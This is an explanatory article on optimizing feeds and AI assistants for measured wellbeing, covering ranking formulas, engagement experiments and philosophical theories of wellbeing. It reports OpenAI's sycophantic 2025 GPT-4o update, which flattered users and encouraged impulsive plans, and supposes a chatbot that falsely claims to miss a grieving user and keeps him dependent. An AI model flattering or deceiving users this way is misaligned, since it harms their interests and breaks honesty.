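# Optimizing for measured user wellbeing and long-term satisfaction

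## What does it mean to optimize a product for wellbeing?

Optimizing a product for wellbeing means designing, training or tuning it so that its users end up better off by some stated measure. Most digital products are optimized for things that are easier to count, such as clicks, viewing time and return visits. Attempts to change this began with social media feeds and recommender systems (software that picks a few items for each user from a very large collection). Since 2025, they have extended to AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

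Suppose a video app is choosing between two videos for the top of a user's feed. One is a compilation of street fights. She will watch it to the end and, an hour later, wish she had skipped it. The other is a lesson on repairing a bicycle. She may well scroll past it, but if she watches it she will be glad she did. If the app ranks videos by the chance that she keeps watching, it puts the fights first. Companies have known about such cases for years. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more, on average, with posts that come close to breaking the platform's rules, even when they later report disliking them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites his remark. The review grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

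A user's choices are what she does, such as opening a video and continuing to watch. Her stated preferences are what she says she wants, or what she later says she thought of the video. Her interests are what is good for her, whatever she does or says. With the street fights, her choice conflicts with both her stated preference and her interest. But stated preferences and interests can also differ. Cunningham and colleagues mention diet videos, which may be fine for many viewers but bad for someone with an eating disorder. Such a viewer might watch every one of them and sincerely answer that each was worth her time, so neither her viewing history nor her answers would reveal the harm.

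Companies can easily record choices, but they can collect stated preferences only from the minority of users who answer questions, and they cannot observe interests directly. This largely explains why the industry came to rely on clicks. Recommender systems started with ratings. GroupLens, one of the first, asked readers of the Usenet discussion forum in the mid-1990s to rate posts with a single keystroke, and Netflix began with star ratings. Few people would rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to clicks and purchases, according to *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's account of a 2020 workshop on recommender systems. Early news recommenders then treated a click on a headline as a sign that the reader valued the article, which led to clickbait because a headline could attract clicks even when the article had little value.

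Engagement is the industry's word for what a user does with an item or a product, such as clicking, liking, commenting or watching. Retention is whether users choose to come back, which companies count by day, week or month. Ranking by predicted engagement raises retention. Several platforms told the workshop behind the 2024 review that users they moved to a roughly chronological feed spent much less time on the platform and returned less often, for months or years. However, the ranking formulas in the comparison included many terms besides predicted engagement.

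### Value functions and reward signals

Meta (2023) described how ranking works in Explore, the part of Instagram where people look for something new. Fast, rough models first pull candidates out of billions of posts and thin them out. A heavier neural network then takes the best 100 and predicts, for each one, the probability that this user will click on it, like it, or ask to see less of its kind. A value function, the formula that combines such predictions into a single score, does the rest:

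Score = a × P(click) + b × P(like) − c × P(see less) + …

Each P is a predicted probability, and a, b and c are weights that engineers can tune. Posts appear in order of score, after a final pass that can filter out harmful items and break up runs of posts by one author. Meta calls the score its approximation of the value a post brings to the user, but every term Meta names is a prediction about the user's behaviour.

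In an invented example, the formula gives a weight of 1 to the probability of finishing the video, 2 to liking it and −5 to asking to see less. For the street fights these probabilities are 0.80, 0.05 and 0.02, so the score is 0.80 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.80. For the bicycle lesson they are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.01, so the score is 0.50 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.65, and the fights rank first. Suppose the company adds a fourth term, the probability that the user would answer yes to "was this worth your time?", which is 0.2 for the fights and 0.7 for the lesson. If this term has weight w, the scores become 0.80 + 0.2w and 0.65 + 0.7w, and the lesson ranks first once w exceeds 0.3. With a smaller weight, the fights would still rank first for this user, even though the company could truthfully say that it uses surveys in ranking.

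Outsiders seldom learn the weights. In January 2026, X published the code of its "For You" feed without the numerical values. The trade site PPC Land (2026) found that the code predicts 15 actions, with positive weights on welcome ones such as replies and reposts, and negative weights on others such as blocks and reports. An earlier release, when X was still Twitter, had included the values, and the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that predicted negative feedback had a high weight. The institute also warned that platforms change these numbers often.

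An AI assistant writes its answers instead of selecting them from existing content, so a company's aims enter mainly through training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes fine-tuning a base model on good answers written by people or other models, then applying reinforcement learning. In that second stage, the model produces responses to a prompt, engineers score them with a numerical reward signal, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several such signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the resulting model, much as the weights a, b and c shape a feed.

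Despite this resemblance, the weights in a value function are easier to change than the effects of a reward signal. The weights apply only at ranking, so engineers can adjust them without changing the models that make the predictions. A reward signal changes the model itself, so a company that wants to remove its effect has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

### Four senses of "optimize"

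Companies use A/B tests to measure the effect of a new weight or model. They give the changed product to randomly chosen users, leave the others on the old one and compare the two groups. Because users were assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck is due to the change. These tests typically last one or two weeks on feeds. To measure longer-term effects, a company keeps a holdout group of users on the old version for months while everyone else receives the new features.

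Short-term and long-term results can disagree, as two cases in the review by Cunningham and colleagues show. When YouTube ranked sensational, tabloid-like videos lower, people were watching 0.5% less after three weeks, but by three months viewing had recovered and was higher than in the holdout group. Facebook did the opposite for a random group of users, removing some of the quality terms from their ranking, including those against clickbait. These users saw about 0.4% more posts after one month but were less active overall than other users after two years. A company that judged by the first few weeks would have misjudged the long-term effect on activity both times. Both results concern activity, however, and more active users may or may not be better off.

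A metric can therefore act as a goal at different heights in a company, and the same review separates four of them.

| Level | What it governs | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | What a whole company or a team counts as success | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
| Team goal over 6–12 months | Whether a team's changes, taken together, beat a holdout group | Difference in daily active users, posts seen, quality |
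| Launch decision after 1–2 weeks | Whether a single change goes out to everyone | Difference in clicks, posts seen, quality |
| Weight in the value function | The order of items in one person's feed | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

"We optimize for wellbeing" could refer to any row of the table, and it can be true of one row and false of another. A company may report user satisfaction to its board while its feed ranks by predicted clicks. A feed may also rank partly by predicted survey answers while the company's goal is retention. Several platforms reported that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention, which gives them a commercial reason to include such a model in the value function. If they keep the survey term only while it brings people back, retention is the goal and the survey is a means to it. A higher-level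 goal can also determine the weights below it. Meta describes a process in which engineers choose a goal metric and the losses they will tolerate on other metrics, and an automated search then tests weights on live users, sometimes for more than a month, so whoever picks the goal metric in effect picks the weights. For an assistant, the bottom row of the table would be the weight of one reward signal among the others.

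### Three steps that can each fail

Any attempt to optimize a product for wellbeing takes three steps. First, someone chooses an account of what it means to be better off. Second, someone turns that account into a quantity the company can measure repeatedly, which Partnership on AI calls operationalizing it. Third, the company acts on the measure by giving it a weight, using it in launch decisions or making it one of its goals.

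Any one of these can go wrong even when the other two are right. Suppose the video company decides that wellbeing is enjoyment in the moment, measures it accurately with a question in the closing seconds of each video, and gives the answers a large weight. The street fights may still rank higher, because users don't regret watching them until an hour later. In that case the company's account of wellbeing is at fault. Or suppose the company rightly cares whether users are glad to have seen a video, and asks them on a five-point scale whether it was worth their time. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that such scales rarely get answers other than fours and fives, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. If both videos average a little over four, the measure is at fault because it doesn't distinguish between them.

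Action can fail in two opposite ways. In the example above, a weight below 0.3 is too small to matter. A very large weight risks Goodhart's law, in which a proxy (a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters) loses its connection to that thing once people optimize it. Video makers who depend on the survey score will learn to produce whatever raises it. All of these failures leave users no better off, so if an experiment finds no gain in wellbeing, the company cannot tell from that result which step to repair.

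### From "Time Well Spent" to AI assistants

The public argument goes back to 2013, when Tristan Harris, a design ethicist at Google, showed colleagues slides titled "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention". He argued, according to Quartz's *Technology's "Time Well Spent" movement has lost its meaning*, that small design elements such as push notifications and infinite scroll become massive distractions at the scale of a large company. The slides spread through Google and led to a movement called "Time Well Spent". In 2018 Harris founded a non-profit with Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando to continue the work, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *About Us*.

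The large companies took up the theme that same year. Zuckerberg made "time well spent" on Facebook his aim for 2018. Facebook began to favour posts that start conversations between friends, a change Mosseri announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). Zuckerberg expected it to reduce the time people spent on Facebook (Fortune, 2018). Google announced usage dashboards and app timers in May (The Next Web, 2018), and Apple announced similar tools in June (*iOS 12 introduces new features to reduce interruptions and manage Screen Time*, 2018). Facebook changed its value function, whereas the timers let people limit their own use and left the ranking of content as it was.

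The Center for Humane Technology claims that the movement sparked these changes. Zuckerberg's wording supports the claim for Facebook, but neither Apple's announcement nor Mosseri's mentions the movement. Harris was not satisfied with the changes, because he held that a company that sells advertising will always have a reason to maximize the time people spend, whatever tools it offers. Quartz concluded that a social movement had turned into a marketing strategy. Advertising cannot be the whole explanation for the focus on engagement, though. Partnership on AI observes that engagement also dominates recommendation at public-interest news organizations such as the BBC, because nobody uses a system that produces no engagement.

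The question arose again with AI assistants in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. In training the update, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or praised users without justification. It also fuelled their anger and encouraged their impulsive plans. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but users in the A/B test liked the update, so OpenAI went ahead with the release. It began to withdraw the update within days. The company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

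A thumbs-up is a stated preference, so this problem differed from the street fights, where asking users would have helped. OpenAI had asked users, and they had approved of answers that could harm them. The company added that far more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year before. By August, OpenAI was describing success in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) as users leaving with what they came for done. In the same passage, it said it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which is a measure of retention.

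## How far do people's choices in a product depart from what they say is good for them?

Ranking by engagement assumes that people's choices show what they want, an idea economists call revealed preference. On this assumption, a user who keeps watching videos must find them worth her time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a company that reasons this way to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping the host would take them away. In the paper's mathematical model, a platform that aims only to make its users happy can still make them worse off, because it observes what they do but not how much they get out of it.

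### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

In the model, a user looks at items one after another, and two decision-makers share control of her. System 1 is impulsive. If an item appeals to it, she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If the item doesn't appeal to it, system 2, the deliberate self, decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it correctly predicts how a visit will go on average, including the time that system 1 will waste. Four numbers describe her situation:

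- p, the "moreishness" of the content, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1.
- q, its span, is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants another.
- v is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in the time one item takes.

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going, for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These bring system 2 nothing, and each one costs it W. Adding the phases together gives:

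Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second quantity is negative, she doesn't open the app at all, and both are zero. With invented values of v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Greater span ("salad") | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |
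| More moreish ("junk food") | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Beyond that | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The salad and the junk food both lengthen the average session from five items to eight, so an A/B test on session length would rate them equally. But the salad raises the user's utility from 5 to 8, while the junk food cuts it to 2. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, sessions lengthen until her utility reaches zero and she quits. Engagement rises steadily until then, so the platform gets no warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes session length leaves the user with no net benefit.

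Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose v = 2 + p. At p = 0.5, a session has 6 items and a utility of 6.5, which is better than the starting point. At p = 0.9, it has 14 items and a utility of only 0.5. Engagement can also be a poor guide to utility when system 1 plays no part. A few short repair videos with v = 4 and q = 0.5 keep the user watching for two items and give her a utility of 6, whereas a drawn-out series with v = 1.5 and q = 0.9 keeps her watching for ten and gives her 5. According to the paper's main theorem, the most engaging content can fail to be the most useful only if it is more moreish, or if it takes longer and gives less per item.

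Session length alone cannot distinguish these cases, but other behaviour can help. If the platform inserts a prompt to take a break and many people leave at once, system 1 was probably keeping them there. If autoplay lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. Return visits also provide some information, because system 2 controls them, but it is limited. The user in the table returns for the junk food as well as the salad, since both are better than her alternatives. A fall in utility reduces the number of visitors only when some users have better alternatives than others and start to stay away.

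### What people do when they can limit themselves

The model shows that overuse is possible but doesn't estimate how much occurs. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) provides an estimate from an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads in spring 2020. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers defined addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which use today increases demand tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which people use more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. They tested for each with a separate treatment.

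To measure habit, they offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $50 for every hour by which they cut their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. That is about $2.50 for each hour of use avoided. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. This group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

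To measure self-control, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most users could not override it on the spot. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% set limits that constrained their app use and were still using those limits in the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

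The paper's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This is larger than the 22-minute effect because it includes the effect of habit. In the paper's model, people planning ahead value their use at its true worth to them, but in the moment they act as if each minute had an extra value, which the researchers call temptation. They estimate temptation from the 22-minute effect, cautiously assuming that the limits removed all of it. The extra use strengthens the habit, which raises use on later days. The model predicts that, in the long run, people without self-control problems would use these apps 48 minutes a day less, a 31% reduction. The experiment directly measured a little under half of that reduction, and the rest depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how quickly habits fade. Most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried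 made the estimate larger.

The model of the two selves assumes that people foresee their own use, and these results roughly support that, since the control group underestimated its future use by only about 4%. But the effect of the payments outlasted them, which contradicts the model's assumption that past use leaves the appetite unchanged. It is also doubtful that the deliberate self decides when to start. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that over 70% of participants often or always check their phone as soon as they wake up. This doesn't look like a deliberate decision, though some of them may only be turning off an alarm.

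The 31% is an average over people who differ widely. About 42% of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. In the model, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants were volunteers, and the surveys guided them in setting limits that matched their stated ideal, so an app that only offers limits would probably have a smaller effect. The data also predate the boom in short video, which may have changed the size and nature of the problem.

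### What people see and what they say they want to see

Time is a coarse measure, because a user may be content with how long she spends on a feed but unhappy with what it shows her. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of the content of Twitter feeds in February 2023. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. From the answers, the researchers built a third, hypothetical timeline of the ten tweets each user rated highest.

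The differences below are in standard deviations (sd), a measure of how much ratings ordinarily vary. Tweets in the engagement-based timeline expressed more anger (0.47 sd), were more partisan (0.24 sd) and were more hostile to the reader's political opponents (0.24 sd) than tweets in the chronological timeline. Readers felt angrier after these tweets (0.27 sd) and thought worse of their opponents (0.17 sd), although they also felt slightly happier (0.12 sd).

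Users' choices and their stated satisfaction differed less than these figures might suggest. Users rated the engagement-based tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They preferred the chronological selection only for political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement-based ranking increased the time people spent on the platform, but it hardly improved their stated satisfaction.

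The hypothetical timeline was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-based one, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Milli and colleagues treat this part of the study as exploratory, since they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter had already selected half of those for engagement. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

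A smaller study of young adults suggests the opposite on this last point. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight posts and react on instinct, then asked them to divide ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they would want in an ideal feed. Participants gave more coins to reliable sources but did not engage with them more. In interviews, 20 participants then built a feed from 15 real Facebook posts and compared it with the same posts ranked by engagement. Their feeds favoured trustworthy sources, especially near the top, and mixed political views about as much as the engagement ranking did. Most of them found their own feeds more satisfying.

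However, each of these people chose one of three fictional users, such as an undecided 18-year-old, and curated news for that person rather than for themselves. The study also cannot show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded four people who had none. Their threshold for a gap was low. People met it if they engaged with low-quality news and then gave that kind of post one coin or fewer, when an even split would have given each post 1.25. The results may differ from the Twitter audit's because the pools of posts were different, or because people recommend balanced news to others but ask for more agreeable news for themselves.

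### Does the gap show what is in the user's interest?

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the preferences of system 2 are the person's actual preferences, and their formulas cannot test this assumption. Suppose a user says in a survey that she wants lessons on repairing bicycles and then never watches one. She may lack self-control, or she may enjoy the thought of being someone who repairs bicycles more than she would enjoy learning how, in which case her choices are the better guide to her preferences. People also give answers that make them look good. Kim and colleagues used fictional users partly for this reason. They concede that true preferences may be impossible to determine, but they consider answers given after reflection a closer approximation than clicks.

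Choices with money at stake are stronger evidence than statements alone. Participants in *Digital Addiction* were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limit tool for three weeks. When they compared the bonus for using their phones less with a fixed payment, 24% said they valued the bonus more highly because they wanted the incentive. Other research has found that people sometimes accept such restrictions to please the experimenter or because they are confused. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept resetting and using the limits for 12 weeks, and that those who did so tended to score higher on other measures of self-control problems.

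Yet a sincere and costly plan can still be mistaken. A person who sets a limit on Sunday may underestimate how much she will need a laugh on Wednesday evening. Deliberate preferences can also be worse than impulsive ones by other standards. The Twitter users who asked for fewer tweets from their opponents did so in a survey they answered at leisure, and Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be partly a considered preference. Even when people's choices match what they say, the product may not be good for them, as with the users who liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

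After three weeks of the bonus for using less, participants scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of subjective wellbeing. They reported better concentration and less distraction, but no statistically detectable change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The limit tool had a smaller effect on the index, which could have been due to chance. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues warn against inferring that a product harms people because they use it too much. Under simplifying assumptions, they estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year, while estimates of the benefit to consumers from individual platforms range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. Three weeks is a short time, and experiments in which people leave a platform altogether offer a further test.

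If wellbeing consists of happiness or satisfaction with life, these results give little reason to favor people's plans over their choices. The results give more reason to do so if living by one's own plans is itself part of wellbeing, because both treatments brought participants' screen time closer to the amount they called ideal.

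## Which theory of wellbeing does a metric encode?

Whether the participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment ended up better off depends on what wellbeing is. A company that chooses a metric takes a position on what wellbeing is, even if nobody there has thought about it.

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, which *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) calls hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective-list theories. Social scientists and governments often prefer a fourth theory, that people are well off to the extent that they are satisfied with their lives as a whole.

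To compare the theories, suppose a man has talked to a chatbot most evenings since his wife died. One version soothes him by listening, agreeing that nobody else could understand, and talking for as long as he likes. The other version also listens, but then asks whether he has called his old friends and encourages him to accept their invitations. He feels better right after talking to the soothing version. With the other, he starts having dinner with two friends every week, though he finds the first dinners painful and often wishes the chatbot would drop the subject.

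### Hedonism

For a hedonist, wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. The hedonist Jeremy Bentham valued an experience by its intensity and duration, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. A question about mood at the end of a session covers only part of what a hedonist would measure, because it leaves out most of the day.

Suppose the widower rates his mood from 0 to 10. With the soothing version, his mood is 7 during an hour-long session and averages 4 over his other 15 waking hours. With the version that urges contact, it is 5 during the session but averages 4.5 over the rest of the day because he sees more of his friends. A survey at the end of the session would favor the soothing version. Over the whole day, however, his average is about 4.2 with the soothing version and 4.5 with the other, so a hedonist should prefer the other. If seeing his friends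 made no difference to the rest of his day, a hedonist should prefer the soothing version.

To find out, a company would have to measure his mood away from the product. *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* (Plant, 2025) describes one tool for this, the Day Reconstruction Method. Respondents divide the previous day into episodes and recall how they felt in each.

Even a full day of mood ratings can miss deep distress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) describes a deeply distressed person who keeps busy enough to have a mostly pleasant day, apart from breaking down in tears in occasional quiet moments. Some philosophers therefore identify happiness with a person's overall emotional condition, roughly the opposite of depression or anxiety. The widower may be using the soothing chatbot to keep busy in the same way, and a depression questionnaire would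 be more likely than an average of his moods to detect any underlying distress.

The widower may also prefer to feel his grief. Parfit argues that pleasures have no common quality except that people want them while they have them, so the better experience is the one a person prefers. He cites Sigmund Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. If the widower would rather remember his wife clearly and hurt, a survey that asks how good he feels measures the wrong thing, even under this form of hedonism.

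The most famous objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives while they believed it was all real. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests they care about more than how life feels. The soothing chatbot raises a smaller version of the problem. If it falsely tells the widower that it has missed him all day, a hedonist must still count all the comfort he feels toward his wellbeing.

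Hedonists can reply that their theory explains why people distrust the machine, since people who care about real activities for their own sake tend to get more pleasure from them. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, the philosopher L. W. Sumner adds that people may refuse the machine merely because it could break down or fall into the hands of sadists. But he rejects the view that wellbeing consists only of mental states. Someone who discovers that his friends faked their affection is hurt and angry, so he must have cared about more than how things seemed. Sumner suggests that enjoyment might require a real object, so that a person enjoys a game of tennis only if he is actually playing. On that account, the widower enjoys company in the evenings only if a chatbot is company, which a mood survey can't measure.

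### Desire theories

Desire theories hold that people are better off when they get what they want, whether or not they find out. Economists adopted this view partly because choices are easier to observe than pleasure. A company that treats clicks, long sessions or thumbs-up ratings as proof of benefit relies on a simple form of desire theory.

The widower wants the soothing version every evening and gets it. If wellbeing is the sum of his fulfilled desires, each weighted by its strength, that version is clearly better for him. Parfit objects to such sums by imagining a drug that gives no pleasure but makes whoever takes it wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire will become painful unless it is satisfied within the hour, and the supply is free and endless. Each dose fulfils a strong desire, so the sum keeps growing, yet hardly anyone would think the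 addiction had improved the person's life.

Parfit concludes that desire theories are more plausible if they count only global preferences, which concern a person's life, or some part of it, as a whole. If the widower would rather not be someone who needs a chatbot every night, his global preference is for the version that urges contact. To record that preference, a survey would need a question about whether he is glad of the part the chatbot plays in his life. A question about last night's conversation would mostly record a local preference.

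"Was this worth your time?" and questions about regret fall in between. They ask for a judgement after the impulse has passed, but usually about a single item. The absence of regret also cannot show that someone made the better choice. In one of Parfit's examples, a man stays at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party and never regrets it, but he would not have regretted the party either. Parfit's solution is to compare how glad he would have been in each case. In an A/B test, each user normally gets only one version, and both groups may report no regret. A yes-or-no question about regret would then show no difference, even if one group was mildly glad and the other very glad.

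People can also want the wrong thing because they don't know the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on wellbeing gives the example of an orphan who has lived in a monastery since childhood and chooses to stay a monk because he has no idea what life as a cook or gardener would be like. Informed-desire theories count what a person would want if he knew all the relevant facts. The widower, early in his grief, may be unable to imagine enjoying a dinner again. A company can't give him full information through a questionnaire, but it could come closer by letting him try each version for a month before asking which he prefers.

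The usual counterexample to informed-desire theories comes from John Rawls. In it, a brilliant mathematician, fully aware of her options, wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that, if she is informed and not neurotic, counting grass is the best life for her. Others conclude that some things are good for people regardless of what they want. Defenders of desire theories sometimes reply that real people who knew the facts would never want anything so odd. Parfit considers this reply inadequate, because anyone who admits that the imagined preference could be bad for her has already given up the theory.

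### Life satisfaction

Plant quotes a standard survey question, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?", which people answer on a scale from 0 to 10. The UK Treasury uses life satisfaction as its main measure when it appraises policies by their effect on wellbeing. Much of the appeal of life satisfaction is that respondents decide for themselves what matters. A man who values his work above comfort can report a high score even if he is gloomy.

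Sumner's theory, in his 1996 book *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, is the best-known version. He adds two conditions, which Plant quotes. A person's satisfaction must be informed, and it must be autonomous, meaning nobody has manipulated him into it. So someone who is content only because he doesn't know his partner is unfaithful is not doing well. If the soothing chatbot has let the widower believe that his friends have forgotten him, and he has accepted it, his satisfaction fails the first condition. It would fail the second if the chatbot had talked him into it, but his survey score would be the same whether or not his satisfaction met the conditions.

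The theory gives no fixed ranking of the two chatbots, because the ranking depends on how the widower judges his life, and his perspective can shift. The entry on happiness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person might be highly satisfied with his life after a funeral and dissatisfied after a school reunion, without being mistaken either time. Similarly, soothing talk about gratitude could raise the widower's score without changing anything else in his life, and dinner with two happily married friends could lower it.

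The philosopher Daniel Haybron objects that people have no settled way to add up the good and bad in their lives, or to decide how good a life must be to count as satisfactory, so their scores are partly arbitrary. Plant replies that a supporter of the theory should welcome this freedom, because the theory makes people the authority on their own lives. Plant's own objection is that the theory gives them too much authority. Suppose a man decides on Monday that all that matters is having studied philosophy, which he has done, and on Tuesday that all that matters is being King of England. Under the theory, his wellbeing would fall overnight from the highest possible level to the lowest, although only his opinion had changed. Sumner's conditions don't prevent this, since the man may be well informed and free from manipulation on both days.

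Plant also argues that the life-satisfaction theory is the same as Parfit's global desire theory, because people can judge their lives as a whole only by comparing them with how they want them to go. If he is right, a life-satisfaction score and a question about the chatbot's place in the user's life rest on the same kind of theory. He still thinks life-satisfaction surveys are useful evidence about wellbeing, but not the ideal measure. Young children, for example, cannot evaluate their whole lives, yet their lives can clearly go well or badly.

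### Objective lists

According to objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. He also lists bad things, such as being deceived or manipulated and losing one's liberty. Some versions, often called eudaimonic after Aristotle's word for a flourishing life, explain such lists by appeal to human nature. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for training AI models to improve users' wellbeing, summarize the philosopher Martha Nussbaum as tying wellbeing to achieving one's full human potential. Haybron (2008), in *Happiness, the self and human flourishing*, grounds wellbeing in self-fulfilment, of which authentic happiness is only a part.

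If friendship is on the list, the version of the chatbot that urges contact has a large advantage, even if the widower enjoys his evenings less. But autonomy may be on the list too, and a chatbot that nags him every night could do badly on it. A theory with several goods needs a way to weigh them, which the list alone doesn't provide.

Companies can track such goods with scores for loneliness, autonomy or skill. A skill test directly checks whether someone has learned something, but a loneliness questionnaire records how people feel. If the widower thinks of the chatbot as a friend, he may report little loneliness while seeing nobody. *The Elements of Well-Being* similarly points out that a person can feel satisfied with his life while deluded about whether he has good friends. Someone who believes that friendship itself matters would also want to know how often people see their friends.

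Critics call these theories elitist because they imply that something can benefit people who neither want nor enjoy it. Some supporters agree but reply that an elitist theory may still be true. Parfit describes a compromise in which people benefit from having worthwhile things that they strongly want. Friendship without any pleasure would then be worth little, and so would pleasure in something worthless. On this view, the dinners do the widower little good until he wants them.

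The company cannot measure wellbeing under the compromise theory by averaging enjoyment and social contact separately. If half the users enjoy their evenings but see no friends, and the other half see friends but don't enjoy it, both averages may look reasonable although no user has both enjoyment and contact. The company would have to count the users who score well on both measures.

### What the common metrics record

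The table matches each metric to its nearest theory and shows which version of the chatbot would probably score higher.

| Metric | Nearest theory | What it can miss | Higher score for the widower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood after a session | Hedonism | The rest of the day | Soothing |
| Mood through the day | Hedonism | Whether his comfort rests on a false belief | Urging contact, on the figures above |
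| Thumbs-up, session length | Actual desires of the moment | What he wants for his life as a whole | Soothing |
| "Worth your time", regret | Actual desires, looking back | How glad the alternative would have made him | Depends on when the company asks |
| Preference after trying both | Informed desires | Facts he still doesn't know | Probably urging contact |
| Life satisfaction, 0–10 | Life satisfaction | Changes in his standards | Either |
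| Loneliness, autonomy or skill | Objective list | Whether he wants or enjoys these goods | Urging contact on loneliness, perhaps soothing on autonomy |
| Retention | None | Why he comes back | Probably soothing |

Retention fits none of the theories because people return for many reasons. The widower may come back because the chatbot cheers him up, because he has found it useful on reflection, out of habit, or because he has nobody else to talk to. Each reason matters differently to his wellbeing, and on some theories the last doesn't matter at all. Retention comes closest to an actual-desire theory, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' model a return visit shows only that the product beats the user's alternatives. A chatbot could therefore retain the widower by leaving his alternatives poor. If the other version works, he may need it less and return less often as his life improves.

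### Instruments that claim breadth

A company that measures many things at once may still be choosing a theory of wellbeing. The psychologist Martin Seligman proposed five elements: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment (PERMA). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his approach as a version of the objective-list theory. Anderson and colleagues recommend the PERMA Profiler, a short questionnaire based on these elements, and the Satisfaction with Life Scale for studies of how AI affects users over time.

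These two instruments rest on different theories, so a study that uses both may get different results from each. The dinners could improve the widower's relationships and sense of meaning but lower his satisfaction with life by reminding him how much he has lost. Seligman's list also reflects his own choices. For instance, it has no separate entry for faith or money.

The Flourishing AI Benchmark does include both. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes this test of AI models, which the company Gloo directed. Some of its 1,229 questions have correct answers, and others describe realistic situations and call for free-text replies. Other AI models grade these replies in the role of experts. The best of the 28 models in the first round scored 72 out of 100. Models did especially poorly on faith, character and meaning.

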